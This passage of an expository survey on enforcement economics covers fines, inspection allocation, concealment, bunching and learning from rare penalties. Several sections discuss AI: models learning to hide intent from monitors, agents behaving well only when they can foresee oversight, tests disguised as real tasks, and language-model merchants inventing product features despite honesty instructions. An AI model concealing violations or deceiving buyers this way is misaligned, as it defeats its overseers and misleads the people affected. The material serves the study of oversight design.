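|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fines | 1.4% | 9.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | 20.5% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | 2.8% | 9.9% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Fines for high priority violators doubled | 1.0% | 9.3% | $360 | $1.48 million |

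Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. To prevent that rise, the EPA would have to collect 519 per cent more in fines. Escalating further by doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damage by only about 3 per cent.

The figures are uncertain; the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average fine of $1,980 runs from $1,465 to $6,750. The records also left out small improvements in how plants operate. More importantly for choosing where to inspect, the simulations changed the fines and removed the other costs of high priority status, but kept the rule that assigns inspections by status. They therefore show the value of escalating penalties, but not of the extra inspections. The estimates also do not establish whether the EPA is committed to its policy, because Blundell and colleagues took its behaviour from the records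 without modelling its aims.

Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, reached a conclusion about water pollution that seems to conflict with this. They assumed that regulators learn of violations easily, through companies' own reports, but find it hard to impose fines because of staff time, court cases and political pressure. It then takes little effort to maintain the threat of fines against a company that rarely violates, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out.

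Suppose a frequent violator exceeds its limit 20 times a year and an infrequent one does so once, and both face an expected fine of 20 per violation. Raising the expected fine to 21 prevents 0.1 violations a year by the frequent violator and 0.01 by the infrequent one. The regulator has to impose about 18 more in fines on the frequent violator and about 0.8 more on the infrequent one, which is 180 and 80 for each violation prevented. Although the frequent violator responds ten times as strongly, preventing each of its violations takes more than twice as much in added fines.

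Using data on large industrial plants under the Clean Water Act, Shimshack and Ward found that an additional sanction prevented about ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Frequent violators responded more strongly, but the cost of sanctioning them outweighed the benefit of that stronger response.

The two studies can be reconciled. Shimshack and Ward asked where to direct one more sanction when regulators already treat frequent violators much more harshly. Blundell and colleagues also found little benefit from further escalation. Shimshack and Ward's model treats companies as fixed types, so it leaves out the incentive to keep a good record, on which Harrington's result depends. Together, the studies support some escalation but give little reason to increase it where it is already steep.

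### Tipping a group into compliance

Sometimes inspectors can easily detect violations but have only enough staff to punish a few. An agent's chance of being punished then depends on how many others break the rules. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed this situation in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009).

If an enforcer can impose ten sanctions a month on 100 agents with a deterrence threshold of 0.2, it is stable for everyone to violate and also for everyone to comply. When everyone violates, each agent faces a 10/100 = 0.1 chance of a sanction, so everyone keeps violating. When nobody violates, a lone violator is certain to be sanctioned, so everyone keeps complying. The dividing line is 50 violators, because 10/50 = 0.2.

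A temporary increase in sanctions can move the group from widespread violation to compliance. With 25 sanctions a month, the chance of punishment is 0.25 even when all 100 agents violate. Suppose 20 agents a month respond by switching to compliance. After three months, 40 violators remain, and the enforcer can go back to ten sanctions a month because the chance of punishment, 10/40, is still above the threshold. The remaining violators stop over the next two months. If the enforcer cut back with 60 violators left, the chance of punishment would fall to 0.17 and violations would spread again.

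The crackdown takes 95 sanctions in all, 25 in each of the first three months and ten in each of the next two. Without it, the enforcer would impose more than that within ten months and still face 100 violators.

Kleiman and Kilmer also showed that an enforcer can tip a group into compliance with fewer sanctions by concentrating them. For example, an enforcer with only ten sanctions could publish a list of all 100 agents and promise to punish violators in that order. The first ten comply because they are certain to be punished if they violate. The next ten then face the same certainty, and so on down the list. This works provided that agents believe the promise and can see or work out that those above them have stopped violating. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends a version of Kleiman's approach in which the authorities warn potential fraudsters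 and then punish a few violators quickly and heavily.

Tipping depends on sanctions being scarcer than inspections. If the enforcer could inspect only ten of the 100 agents at random, a lone violator would have a 0.1 probability of being detected however well everyone else behaved, and universal compliance would not last. Complaints or other reports that led inspectors to the violator would restore tipping. Tipping also requires the enforcer to keep its capacity when there is nobody to punish. With only one sanction a month, compliance would collapse if more than five agents violated at once.

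### Learning only from the sites inspected

So far, we have assumed that the regulator knows what each site gains from a violation. In practice, it often has to predict where violations are likely from past inspections, which provide no information about the places it did not check. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, cite New York City's search for illegally divided homes. After analysts began combining city records to predict dangerous buildings, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13 to more than 70 per cent. Inspectors were using their time much better, but that share doesn't show how many dangerous buildings the predictions missed.

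In their model, a site switches unpredictably between a risky state, in which opportunities for violations arise, and a safe state, in which they don't. The enforcer can't see the state. A detected violation proves that the site is risky, and a period of monitoring without a detection makes it less likely that the site is risky. Without monitoring, the enforcer's estimate of that likelihood drifts back to the long-run average because the state may have changed.

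Suppose a site changes state once a month on average and is therefore risky half the time. A risky site has four opportunities a month, and for now agents take all of them. Each undetected violation does harm of 1, and full monitoring stops every violation at a cost of 1.5 a month. If b is the enforcer's belief that the site is risky, monitoring prevents expected harm of 4b, so it pays for itself when b is above 0.375. While nothing is found, the belief changes at the monthly rate

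(1 − b) − b − 4yb(1 − b),

where y is the share of full monitoring in use. The first two terms reflect the site's changes of state, and the last reflects what the enforcer learns from finding nothing.

An enforcer that ignores its data keeps b at 0.5 and monitors all the time, at a cost of 1.5 a month. One that updates b but monitors only when doing so lowers its immediate cost will monitor fully until b falls to 0.375, then monitor less. If it stopped, b would rise again, so it monitors at about 27 per cent of full intensity, which holds b at 0.375. At that belief, monitoring and not monitoring both cost 1.5, so the enforcer's average cost is still 1.5 a month. Che and colleagues proved that if monitoring is the only source of information, using data in this short-sighted way never does better in the long run than ignoring it.

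The data become useful when the enforcer monitors for longer than immediate returns justify. Suppose it keeps monitoring until b reaches 0.25, then holds b there by monitoring at two-thirds intensity. Monitoring then costs 1 a month and undetected violations cost about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. The cost is still 1.5 whenever b is above 0.25, so the average is lower than before. Tips from witnesses or victims can also help a short-sighted enforcer by providing information about sites it isn't monitoring.

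Che and colleagues then let agents who can't see the enforcer's data choose whether to violate. The enforcer can't commit to a monitoring rate, so the penalty paradox returns if it ignores its data or uses them short-sightedly. With the numbers above, agents take 75 per cent of their opportunities to violate if the enforcer ignores its data. They take more if it uses the data short-sightedly, because violations must then be frequent enough to justify monitoring at beliefs below 0.5.

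If an enforcer values information, it monitors more than its immediate returns justify, and agents violate less than they would under a short-sighted enforcer. Higher fines then also reduce violations, so the enforcer's interest in learning substitutes for commitment. This advantage disappears if agents see the same data as the enforcer, because they can then adjust their violations to its current belief until monitoring has no extra value as a source of information. This is a reason to keep detailed inspection histories private, even though an enforcer that can commit to an inspection rate benefits from publicizing it.

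The same reasoning can rank many sites. For each site, the enforcer calculates the highest monitoring cost at which monitoring would still be worthwhile, counting the value of what it might learn. This figure is called the Whittle index, and the enforcer monitors the site where it is highest. Detecting a violation moves a site to the top of the ranking, while a search that finds nothing moves it down. A site that looked safe gradually rises again while it goes unmonitored. The method isn't always optimal for a small number of sites, but mathematicians have shown that under certain conditions it is close to optimal for many sites.

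### When agents doubt the inspector's capacity

Agents also learn from whether inspections happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector's capacity is constrained. A constrained inspector always audits at a low rate, while a functioning one chooses between low and high effort. Even high effort doesn't guarantee an audit. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained.

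In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2 per cent of periods and a functioning inspector making a high effort audits in 80 per cent. The firm initially considers the two types equally likely, so it expects an audit with probability 0.41. If a functioning inspector would have made a high effort, one missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.98/0.2 = 4.9. The probability of a constrained inspector rises to 0.83, and the expected audit rate falls to

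0.83 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15.

An audit finds an existing violation 90 per cent of the time, and a detected violator pays 4 and forfeits the gain of 1. A firm that considers only the current period therefore complies only if the audit probability is at least 1/(0.9 × 5) ≈ 0.22, so one missed audit is enough to make a violation profitable in that period. Detection also ends the relationship, as when a firm loses its licence, so a firm that values its future may comply for longer.

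Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. After enough missed audits, any firm that isn't committed to compliance violates, even though a functioning inspector is making the greatest possible effort. The inspector in this model can't commit to high effort, but doing so wouldn't help in the trap because the firm doubts the inspector's ability to carry it out. Completing an audit would restore some confidence, even if it found nothing. An audit that finds nothing is also evidence that the firm always complies, which reduces the inspector's reason to work hard later.

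The theory does not establish how common such traps are. Lukyanov proved that a long enough run of missed audits leads to a trap, whatever strategies the two sides use beforehand. But the proof guarantees a trap only after 61 periods for a firm that values the next period half as much as the current one, and after 575 for a firm that values it 90 per cent as much. The calculation above suggests that traps may well arise sooner.

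One remedy is to raise the worst-case audit rate, even if that lowers the best-case rate. Suppose the constrained inspector's rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent and the functioning inspector's best rate falls from 80 to 72 per cent. The firm still starts with an expected audit probability of 0.41. After one missed audit, this falls to about 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.22. A second missed audit would lower it to about 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the change only delays the problem.

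### Auditing what people report

When agents apply for benefits, loans or tax relief, the enforcer has to decide which claims to audit. Unlike the ten sites, applicants can choose which type of claim to make, so if the enforcer leaves one type unaudited, dishonest applicants may switch to it.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an enforcer that commits publicly to an audit probability for each type of claim. Suppose claims pay 1, 2 or 3, and the penalty for being caught is 4 for a false claim of 2 and 5 for a false claim of 3. An applicant entitled to 1 will lie if the expected value of a false claim is more than 1. Auditing 25 per cent of claims for 2 reduces the expected value of a false one to 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, and auditing 40 per cent of claims for 3 reduces it to 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. If the enforcer audited every claim for 3 but none for 2, applicants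 entitled to 1 would all claim 2.

At exactly these rates, an applicant entitled to 1 is indifferent between honesty and lying. Das and colleagues assume that applicants coordinate on the equilibrium that is worst for the enforcer, so all of them would lie. The enforcer therefore has to audit slightly more often than the usual deterrence condition requires.

This small difference in audit rates can greatly change what the enforcer earns. Das and colleagues give an example with only the two lower types, in which half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An honest low claimant brings the enforcer a benefit of 3, an honest high claimant brings 4, and a dishonest one brings nothing. Each audit costs 1. If the enforcer audits high claims at a rate just above 0.25, everyone is honest and it earns almost 1.875 per applicant after paying claims and audit costs. At a rate of exactly 0.25,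 the low applicants all lie and it earns 0.25 per applicant. No audit rate is optimal, because any rate above 0.25 can be lowered slightly and still keep everyone honest, but the enforcer can get as close to 1.875 as it likes.

With more types of claim, making everyone honest may require too much auditing. Das and colleagues showed that applicants whose honest claim is worth more than a threshold, the value of the best available lie, then tell the truth, and the rest lie. The enforcer can control which false claim they make by auditing one type just little enough to make it slightly more attractive than the others. The best policy may therefore tolerate some lies and steer them towards the claim that harms the enforcer least. Das and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy by comparing combinations of a threshold and a claim to audit slightly less.

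Higher penalties or cheaper audits never make this enforcer worse off. Under some further assumptions, it gains nothing from waiting to see how many claims of each type arrive before setting its audit rates. If it doesn't know how many applicants are entitled to each amount, it can learn over repeated rounds which rates work, and its average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. An audit in this model always exposes a false claim, so applicants can choose which lie to tell but can't hide it from an audit.

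## Concealment and staying just inside the line

Agents can often lower the detection probability themselves. A factory can discharge its waste at night, and a taxpayer can route income through an account abroad. Let h be the cost of such concealment and p₀ the reduced detection probability of a concealed violation. If the gain an agent gives up by complying counts as a cost, its three options cost

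- g for complying
- pF for violating openly
- h + p₀F for violating and concealing it.

The agent picks the cheapest. The table uses g = 100, p = 0.2, p₀ = 0.02 and h = 60.

| Fine | Comply | Violate openly | Violate and conceal | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 60 | 66 | Violate openly |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 70 | Conceal |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80 | Conceal |
| 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 100 | Comply (tie) |

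A fine of 500 was enough when the agent couldn't hide. Compliance now also requires h + p₀F ≥ g, or

F ≥ (g − h)/p₀ = 40/0.02 = 2,000.

The agent starts concealing once the fine exceeds h/(p − p₀), which is about 333. If the enforcer raises the fine from 300 to 500, it will detect 90 per cent fewer violations even though nobody has started to comply. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which *Deviant Machines* (2026) defines as offenders changing how they offend rather than whether they do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) points out that optimising a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intent, so programs can learn to do the same without planning to.

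More inspections of the usual kind may not help. If p doubles to 0.4 but inspections still miss concealed violations as often as before, the required fine stays at 2,000. Doubling p₀ to 0.04 would halve the fine to 1,000, while raising the cost of concealment from 60 to 90 would alone bring it back to 500. If concealment works perfectly, so that p₀ is zero, no fine deters an agent whose gain exceeds h.

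### What hiding costs

Concealment also weakens Becker's case for very large fines, because the money violators spend on hiding benefits nobody. Suppose agents' gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 200. At a fine of 333, a violation costs about 67 on average, so a third of agents comply and the rest violate openly. At a fine of 500, a concealed violation costs 70 on average, including 60 spent on hiding. Compliance rises only to 35 per cent, and the other 65 per cent of agents conceal their violations.

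Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded from such costs that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best. (Malik uses "avoidance" to mean concealment, whereas tax lawyers use it for legal ways of paying less tax.) Few agents may be able to pay a fine as large as 7,000, and those who can would have a strong reason to buy better concealment. This weakens the argument that such a fine would make everyone in the example comply and so end spending on hiding.

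Malik also found that these costs give the enforcer a reason to screen individuals when deterring everyone isn't worthwhile. In the example, the enforcer could sell licences to violate for 69. Agents who would otherwise spend 60 on hiding and expect to pay 10 in fines would buy one. The enforcer would collect 69 from each instead of 10, and nearly as many agents would comply as before. In Cooter's terms, this replaces a sanction with a price, so it suits only violations the enforcer is willing to permit.

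Courts could respond to concealment by requiring less evidence. *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof* found that when offenders can pay to avoid detection, the best standard of proof is weaker than "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases. Much of the earlier literature favoured a stronger standard. A weaker standard could help by raising p₀, since a well-hidden violation tends to leave little evidence. It would also lead to more wrongful fines, which reduce the reward for complying.

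### Inspections the agent can foresee

An agent that knows which cases inspectors will check can avoid detection by behaving well in those cases, without hiding anything. Gans and Holden address this problem in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). According to the summary in *Blindfold* (2026), their condition is that random oversight deters a utility-maximising agent only if the agent can't learn before acting whether the overseer will check.

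Suppose, in the running example, that inspectors check 20 per cent of cases and find every violation in them, so a fine of 500 is enough to deter violations. But if agents always know when an inspection is coming, they comply in the inspected cases and violate in the other 80 per cent. The inspectors never catch anyone, so a larger fine makes no difference.

Even an unreliable warning does a lot of damage. Suppose a warning precedes 80 per cent of inspections, and the agent also receives a false warning in 20 per cent of the cases that inspectors skip. When there is no warning, the probability of an inspection is

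(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04/0.68 ≈ 0.06.

The required fine rises from 500 to 1,700. At any fine between 200 and 1,700, the agent violates whenever it receives no warning, which is 68 per cent of the time.

Unpredictable inspections keep agents from timing their violations, but they don't help inspectors detect hidden ones. An agent that hides every violation well enough for inspections to miss it doesn't need to predict when inspections will happen. The condition also applies to an agent that works out its best response, so it doesn't show how an agent that learns only from its own history of fines would behave.

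An overseer can also make tests indistinguishable from real work. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a principal tests a possibly misaligned AI on simulated tasks, and the AI can't tell whether a task is real or remember how many tests it has faced. Suppose there are four tests for each real task. A violation then has a four-in-five chance of happening in a test, where it gains the agent nothing and brings a penalty. A penalty of 25 is enough to offset a gain of 100 from a violation on a real task, because 0.8 × 25 = 0.2 × 100.

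With enough tests, a principal who commits to the testing policy can screen out misaligned agents or discipline them as reliably as it wants. Screening still works if the AI sees partial clues about whether a task is real. It also works if the principal can't commit, but testing then helps only if the AI has imperfect recall. All of these results depend on how convincing the simulated tasks are.

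### Redesigned violations and overloaded reviewers

A firm that regulators have caught may change the violation just enough that they have to detect it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can pay to redesign its conduct after each sanction. Because sanctions are limited, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning.

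A simplified version shows what separates them. Suppose the harmful conduct earns the firm 10 a month, the fine is 50, a redesign costs 30, and the regulator detects the current version with probability d each month. A version lasts 1/d months on average, so it earns 10/d before the fine. The original version is worthwhile if 10/d exceeds 50, and a redesign is worthwhile if 10/d exceeds 80. The firm therefore

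- redesigns indefinitely if d is below 0.125
- stops after the first detection if d is between 0.125 and 0.2
- complies from the start if d is 0.2 or more.

Raising d from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the regulator's caseload, from one detection every 20 months to one every 10, but the firm causes harm the whole time in either case. Jin, Sokol and Wagman's main result is that investment in AI monitoring reduces harm only once it crosses a threshold, and below that it may just create more work for the regulator. If the firm uses AI to redesign more cheaply, the threshold rises. In the simplified version, cutting the redesign cost from 30 to 10 raises it from 0.125 to about 0.167.

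The extra work matters most when people have to review what the software flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 firms are violating and reviewers can check 100 flagged firms a month. They choose these firms at random and always reach the right conclusion. The last column gives the fine needed to deter a violation worth 100.

| Monitoring software | Violators flagged | Compliant firms flagged | Total flags | Violators confirmed | Detection probability | Required fine |
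|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 1% | 198 | 51 | 0.25 | 396 |
| More sensitive | 80% | 5% | 650 | 25 | 0.12 | 813 |
| More precise | 50% | 0.5% | 149 | 67 | 0.34 | 298 |

The more sensitive software flags more violators but halves the number that reviewers confirm, because false alarms take up most of their time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman likewise concluded that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

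Congestion can also make widespread violation self-sustaining, as in Kleiman and Kilmer's model of scarce sanctions. If 1,000 firms violated instead of 200, the original software would flag 590 firms, and each violator's chance of being confirmed would fall to about 0.08.

The model assumes that the regulator can't raise the sanction until the first violation is no longer profitable. It also doesn't estimate the threshold for any actual regulator. An agency would need to know its targets' redesign costs to tell whether a larger monitoring budget would deter them or only add to its reviewers' backlog.

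### Tuning the audit rate

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, studied how much to audit when applicants can fake the information used to judge them. Their subject is strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to an automated decision rule. A lender, for example, accepts applicants whose scores exceed a cut-off. An applicant who falls short can improve honestly or fake one of the features used to calculate the score. The lender chooses the scoring rule, an audit rate for each feature and the penalty for faking.

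In one example, an applicant can reach the cut-off by earning a credential, inflating reported income or inflating reported assets, at costs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender audits income and assets at a rate of 5 per cent each, the expected cost of inflating assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is still the lowest of the three, so the applicant inflates assets. At an audit rate of 40 per cent, that cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

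Auditing assets at a rate of 20 per cent would have been enough to stop the applicant from faking them. But if the lender did that and left the audit rate for income at 5 per cent, the applicant would fake income instead and gain 0.4. To deter faking, the lender therefore has to make it unprofitable for every feature. When the number of inspections is fixed and many applicants can each fake different features, finding the best allocation is computationally intractable. The problem is much easier if the lender can buy as many inspections as it wants at a constant price.

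Auditing beyond the level needed for deterrence makes decisions worse, because audits also flag honest applicants. Take a simpler case with one fakeable feature, where half the applicants are qualified and the rest have no honest way to reach the cut-off. Acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.2, and a detected faker ends up 5 worse off than an accepted one. An audit rate of p catches a faker with probability p and wrongly flags a qualified applicant with probability p/4. Faking stops paying when 5p reaches 0.8, at p = 0.16. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula then gives these results:

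| Audit rate | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All unqualified applicants fake | 50% |
| Just under 0.16 | All unqualified applicants still fake | 56% |
| 0.16 | Nobody fakes | 98% |
| 0.5 | Nobody fakes | 94% |
| 0.8 | Nobody fakes | 90% |
| Above 0.8 | Qualified applicants stop applying | 50% |

Accuracy is highest at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Fakers still apply at lower rates, and raising the rate further only increases the number of honest applicants flagged by mistake. This result requires accuracy at the deterrent rate to be higher than with no audits at all. That is easily true here, but it might not be if nearly all applicants were qualified and audits wrongly flagged many of them.

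Different pairs of audit rate and penalty can deter faking equally well but cause different amounts of harm to the wrongly accused. A lender that bears none of the harm from false accusations prefers the largest allowed penalty and few audits, which is Becker's solution. A planner who counts that harm, and thinks it grows faster than the penalty does, prefers a moderate penalty and more audits. In the model, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on the gain from faking, so if that gain doubles, the planner should double the audit rate and keep the penalty the same.

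The sharp peak in the table comes partly from giving all unqualified applicants the same gain and the same loss if caught. When their losses differ, the best single audit rate usually deters only those with the most to lose, so some remaining fraud doesn't mean the audits have failed. The model also covers only one round of applications and assumes that the lender announces its audit rates and keeps to them. If the rate is secret, an applicant who underestimates it will fake even when it is high enough to deter a better-informed applicant.

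In most of the analysis, the chance of detection depends on which features an applicant fakes, not on how much they fake each one. If small fakes are harder to spot, applicants may do better to spread small fakes across several features.

### Bunching below a threshold

Some agents avoid enforcement by staying just short of the threshold that triggers it. If the tax office audits every firm with revenue above €6 million, a firm heading for €6.05 million might turn down an order in December to stay below that level. When many firms do this, they produce bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold. The fine for tax evasion is irrelevant to these firms because they have broken no rule and have nothing to hide. The tax office can change their behaviour by moving the threshold or by making scrutiny rise gradually with revenue.

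Researchers estimate the excess by comparing the actual distribution with what it would probably have looked like without the threshold. They count the firms in narrow revenue bands, leave out the bands near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the omitted bands gives the expected counts there.

Suppose the bands are €100,000 wide and the curve predicts 200, 195 and 190 firms in the three bands just below €6 million. The actual counts are 230, 260 and 330. The excess is 30 + 65 + 140 = 235 firms, about 1.2 times the average predicted count of 195. If these firms would otherwise have been just above the threshold, they would have filled about 1.2 bands there, so the firms that moved furthest lowered their revenue by about €120,000. There should be a matching shortage of firms above the threshold, which is a check on the estimate.

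Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez used this approach to study Spanish firms in *Under the Radar* (2018). A special tax unit monitors firms more closely if their annual revenue is above €6 million. The researchers found an excess of firms just below that level, and it was larger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail. This suggests that closer monitoring worries firms more when inspectors have records to check.

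An excess of firms reporting revenue just below the threshold may include some that sold less and others that concealed sales by leaving them off the books. Data that are harder to misreport, such as electricity use, could help separate the two groups. The estimated excess also depends on how many revenue bands researchers leave out and which curve they fit. Since €6 million is a round number, some firms might cluster near it even without a threshold. Researchers can check for this by looking at other round numbers or at years when the threshold was different. They can make the same comparison for simulated firms near a legal threshold and for language models in training.

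### A tolerance band in a simulated marketplace

Penalty rules with a tolerance band create such a threshold on purpose. An enforcer with noisy evidence may ignore small signs of wrongdoing to avoid punishing honest agents, but a violator can then keep its wrongdoing small enough to stay within the band. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated online marketplace where language models wrote product listings as merchants.

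The merchants could attract buyers by inventing features, such as a false claim that a product was waterproof. When competing for sales, they did so in 63 to 80 per cent of listings even under an instruction to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. It lowered a merchant's reputation, and therefore its sales, by

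c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the tolerance band, r is the merchant's current reputation, and c and λ set the severity. The penalty is harsher for merchants with good reputations because buyers scrutinise their claims less, so each false claim produces fewer complaints.

The band was about 7.5 per cent, somewhat above the 5 per cent of buyers who complained about honest merchants. Honest merchants kept all their sales with the band, 89 per cent under the same rule without it, and 91 per cent under a flat penalty.

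Suppose that 80 per cent of misled buyers complain. If a merchant misleads a share f of its buyers, its complaint rate is 0.05(1 − f) + 0.8f. This rate reaches 0.075 when f is 0.025/0.75, or about 3 per cent, so the merchant can mislead one buyer in 30 without any penalty.

Yang and colleagues calculated that a merchant in their marketplace that optimised perfectly could mislead 2.3 per cent of buyers in this way (a harm of 0.023). The figure rises to 8.8 per cent if only 30 per cent of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20 per cent. The rule fails completely when misled buyers complain hardly more often than the band allows, because even a merchant that misleads everyone then looks acceptable.

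The researchers also told language models to exploit the band, but the models did it badly. Between 47 and 77 per cent of the features they added were false, far too many to stay inside the band. The harm to consumers was 0.24 to 0.35, ten to fifteen times what the calculating merchant would cause, but the merchants' reputations collapsed and they lost sales. Two standard reputation systems without a band allowed about as much harm, so most of it came from merchants overshooting rather than from the band. The four models dated from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones might calibrate better. They would then be harder to punish but would mislead fewer buyers.

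The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They cut their false claims only when the researchers also inserted a note after each fall in reputation. The note prompted them to reconsider recent behaviour that might have lost them sales, but didn't mention honesty. When the models kept the note in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without memory, they went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered. A similarly timed note that didn't mention reputation or sales had almost no effect.

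## How learners respond to rare fines

An agent that learns only from what happens to it can't respond to a fine it has never received. It has an even chance of committing 34 violations in a row without a fine when the detection probability is 0.02, but only three when it is 0.2. Even if the expected fine is the same, the agent may see only gains for much longer at the lower probability.

### A small sample of memories

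Psychologists who study repeated choices have proposed that people recall a few similar occasions and do whatever worked best on those, rather than averaging over all their experience. For example, suppose an agent gains 100 from each violation and has violated many times. Before each decision, it recalls ten random past outcomes of violating and violates again if their average is positive. The expected fine is 120, so a risk-neutral agent that knew the odds would always comply.

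If p is 0.02 and the fine is 6,000, a single fine among the ten outcomes brings the average down to −500, so the agent violates only when it recalls no fine at all. This happens with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If p is 0.2 and the fine is 600, the average stays positive with one fine but not with two, so the agent violates 38 per cent of the time. The table shows other policies with the same expected fine.

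| Detection probability | Fine | Most fines the agent can recall and still violate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6,000 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 1 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 300 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 150 | 6 | 12% |

Raising the inspection rate p from 0.02 to 0.1 more than halves the violation rate. Raising it further, up to 0.4, makes hardly any difference, because the agent recalls more fines but each one is smaller.

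At p = 0.02, the agent would still violate 82 per cent of the time if the fine were 60,000, because that is how often it recalls no fine. For an agent that recalls n outcomes, one fine outweighs all the gains once F reaches ng, which is 1,000 here, so raising F further doesn't reduce violations. The violation rate can't fall below (1 − p)ⁿ, so getting it down to 5 per cent requires a detection probability of about 0.26. An agent with a longer memory would violate less often, about 40 per cent of the time if it recalled 100 outcomes at p = 0.02 and F = 6,000.

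Small samples can also make an agent too cautious. If p is 0.02 and the fine is 1,000, the expected fine is 20, well below the gain from violating. The agent still complies 18 per cent of the time because it happens to recall a fine.

Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, tested a version of this model in which people recall five outcomes. A loss that occurs 2 per cent of the time appears in fewer than one in ten samples of that size. Online participants in groups of four chose 60 times between a "responsible" and a "reckless" option in a game representing behaviour in a pandemic. The reckless option earned 1 point with probability 0.98 and otherwise lost 60, for an average loss of 0.22. In one version, the responsible option always earned zero, which was better on average, but participants chose it only 9 per cent of the time.

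In another version, every reckless choice also carried a penalty of 1.2 points, and participants chose responsibly 85 per cent of the time. That penalty made recklessness much worse on average, so the result alone doesn't support the small-sample model over ordinary calculation. Roth and colleagues therefore added a version in which a reckless choice carried the 1.2-point penalty 95 per cent of the time and earned a bonus of 24 points the rest of the time. Together, the penalty and bonus slightly raised the average payoff from recklessness, but participants still chose responsibly 60 per cent of the time. The five-outcome model had predicted responsible choices 9, 100 and 78 per cent of the time in the three versions, which is the right order but overstates the effect of enforcement.

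The participants had read a full description of the payoffs and their probabilities, so ignorance of the odds can't explain their choices. But the stakes were tiny, and the rare loss represented an infection rather than a fine.

### Stated and experienced probabilities

People often treat a rare loss differently when they only read about it than when they learn about it from experience. *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* explains that psychologists distinguish decisions from description, where people choose once with the odds in front of them, from decisions from experience, where they choose repeatedly and learn the odds from the results. Research on described choices found that people overreact to rare but serious outcomes. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing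 5,000. The expected loss is the same, so most participants were more afraid of the rare, large loss.

An enforcer that relied on this result would choose rare inspections and severe fines. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* calls that choice an overgeneralisation from one-off decisions, and gives an example from college exams. Proctors can draw up a seating map, which helps to prove cheating and justify harsh punishment later. Ido Erev and colleagues asked proctors to delay the map and concentrate on moving students who seemed to be looking around to the front row. Moving students punishes more of them, more gently and on weaker evidence, and it worked better.

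Reading the odds doesn't always make people overreact to a small risk, though. In the version of Roth and colleagues' game with a risk-free responsible option, only 15 per cent of participants chose that option in the first round, when they had read the odds but not yet experienced any outcomes. Roth and colleagues suggest that the overreaction depends on how the choice is presented. An enforcer that publishes its inspection rate therefore can't be sure that people will give a small probability enough weight, let alone too much.

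In most enforcement, agents learn the size of the fine from a description and the probability of detection from experience. Friehe and colleagues point out that authorities usually announce their sanctions, but the public can rarely observe how closely they monitor.

### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of people who faced the same expected fine and had to learn the inspection rate for themselves. Its four studies had 816 participants, some students and the rest recruited online. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, participants had many opportunities to earn more money by reporting a false result. In the first stage, nobody checked. Before the second, the researchers announced that they would verify a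 random sample of answers and fine every false one they found. One group then faced frequent checks and small fines, and the other rare checks and large fines.

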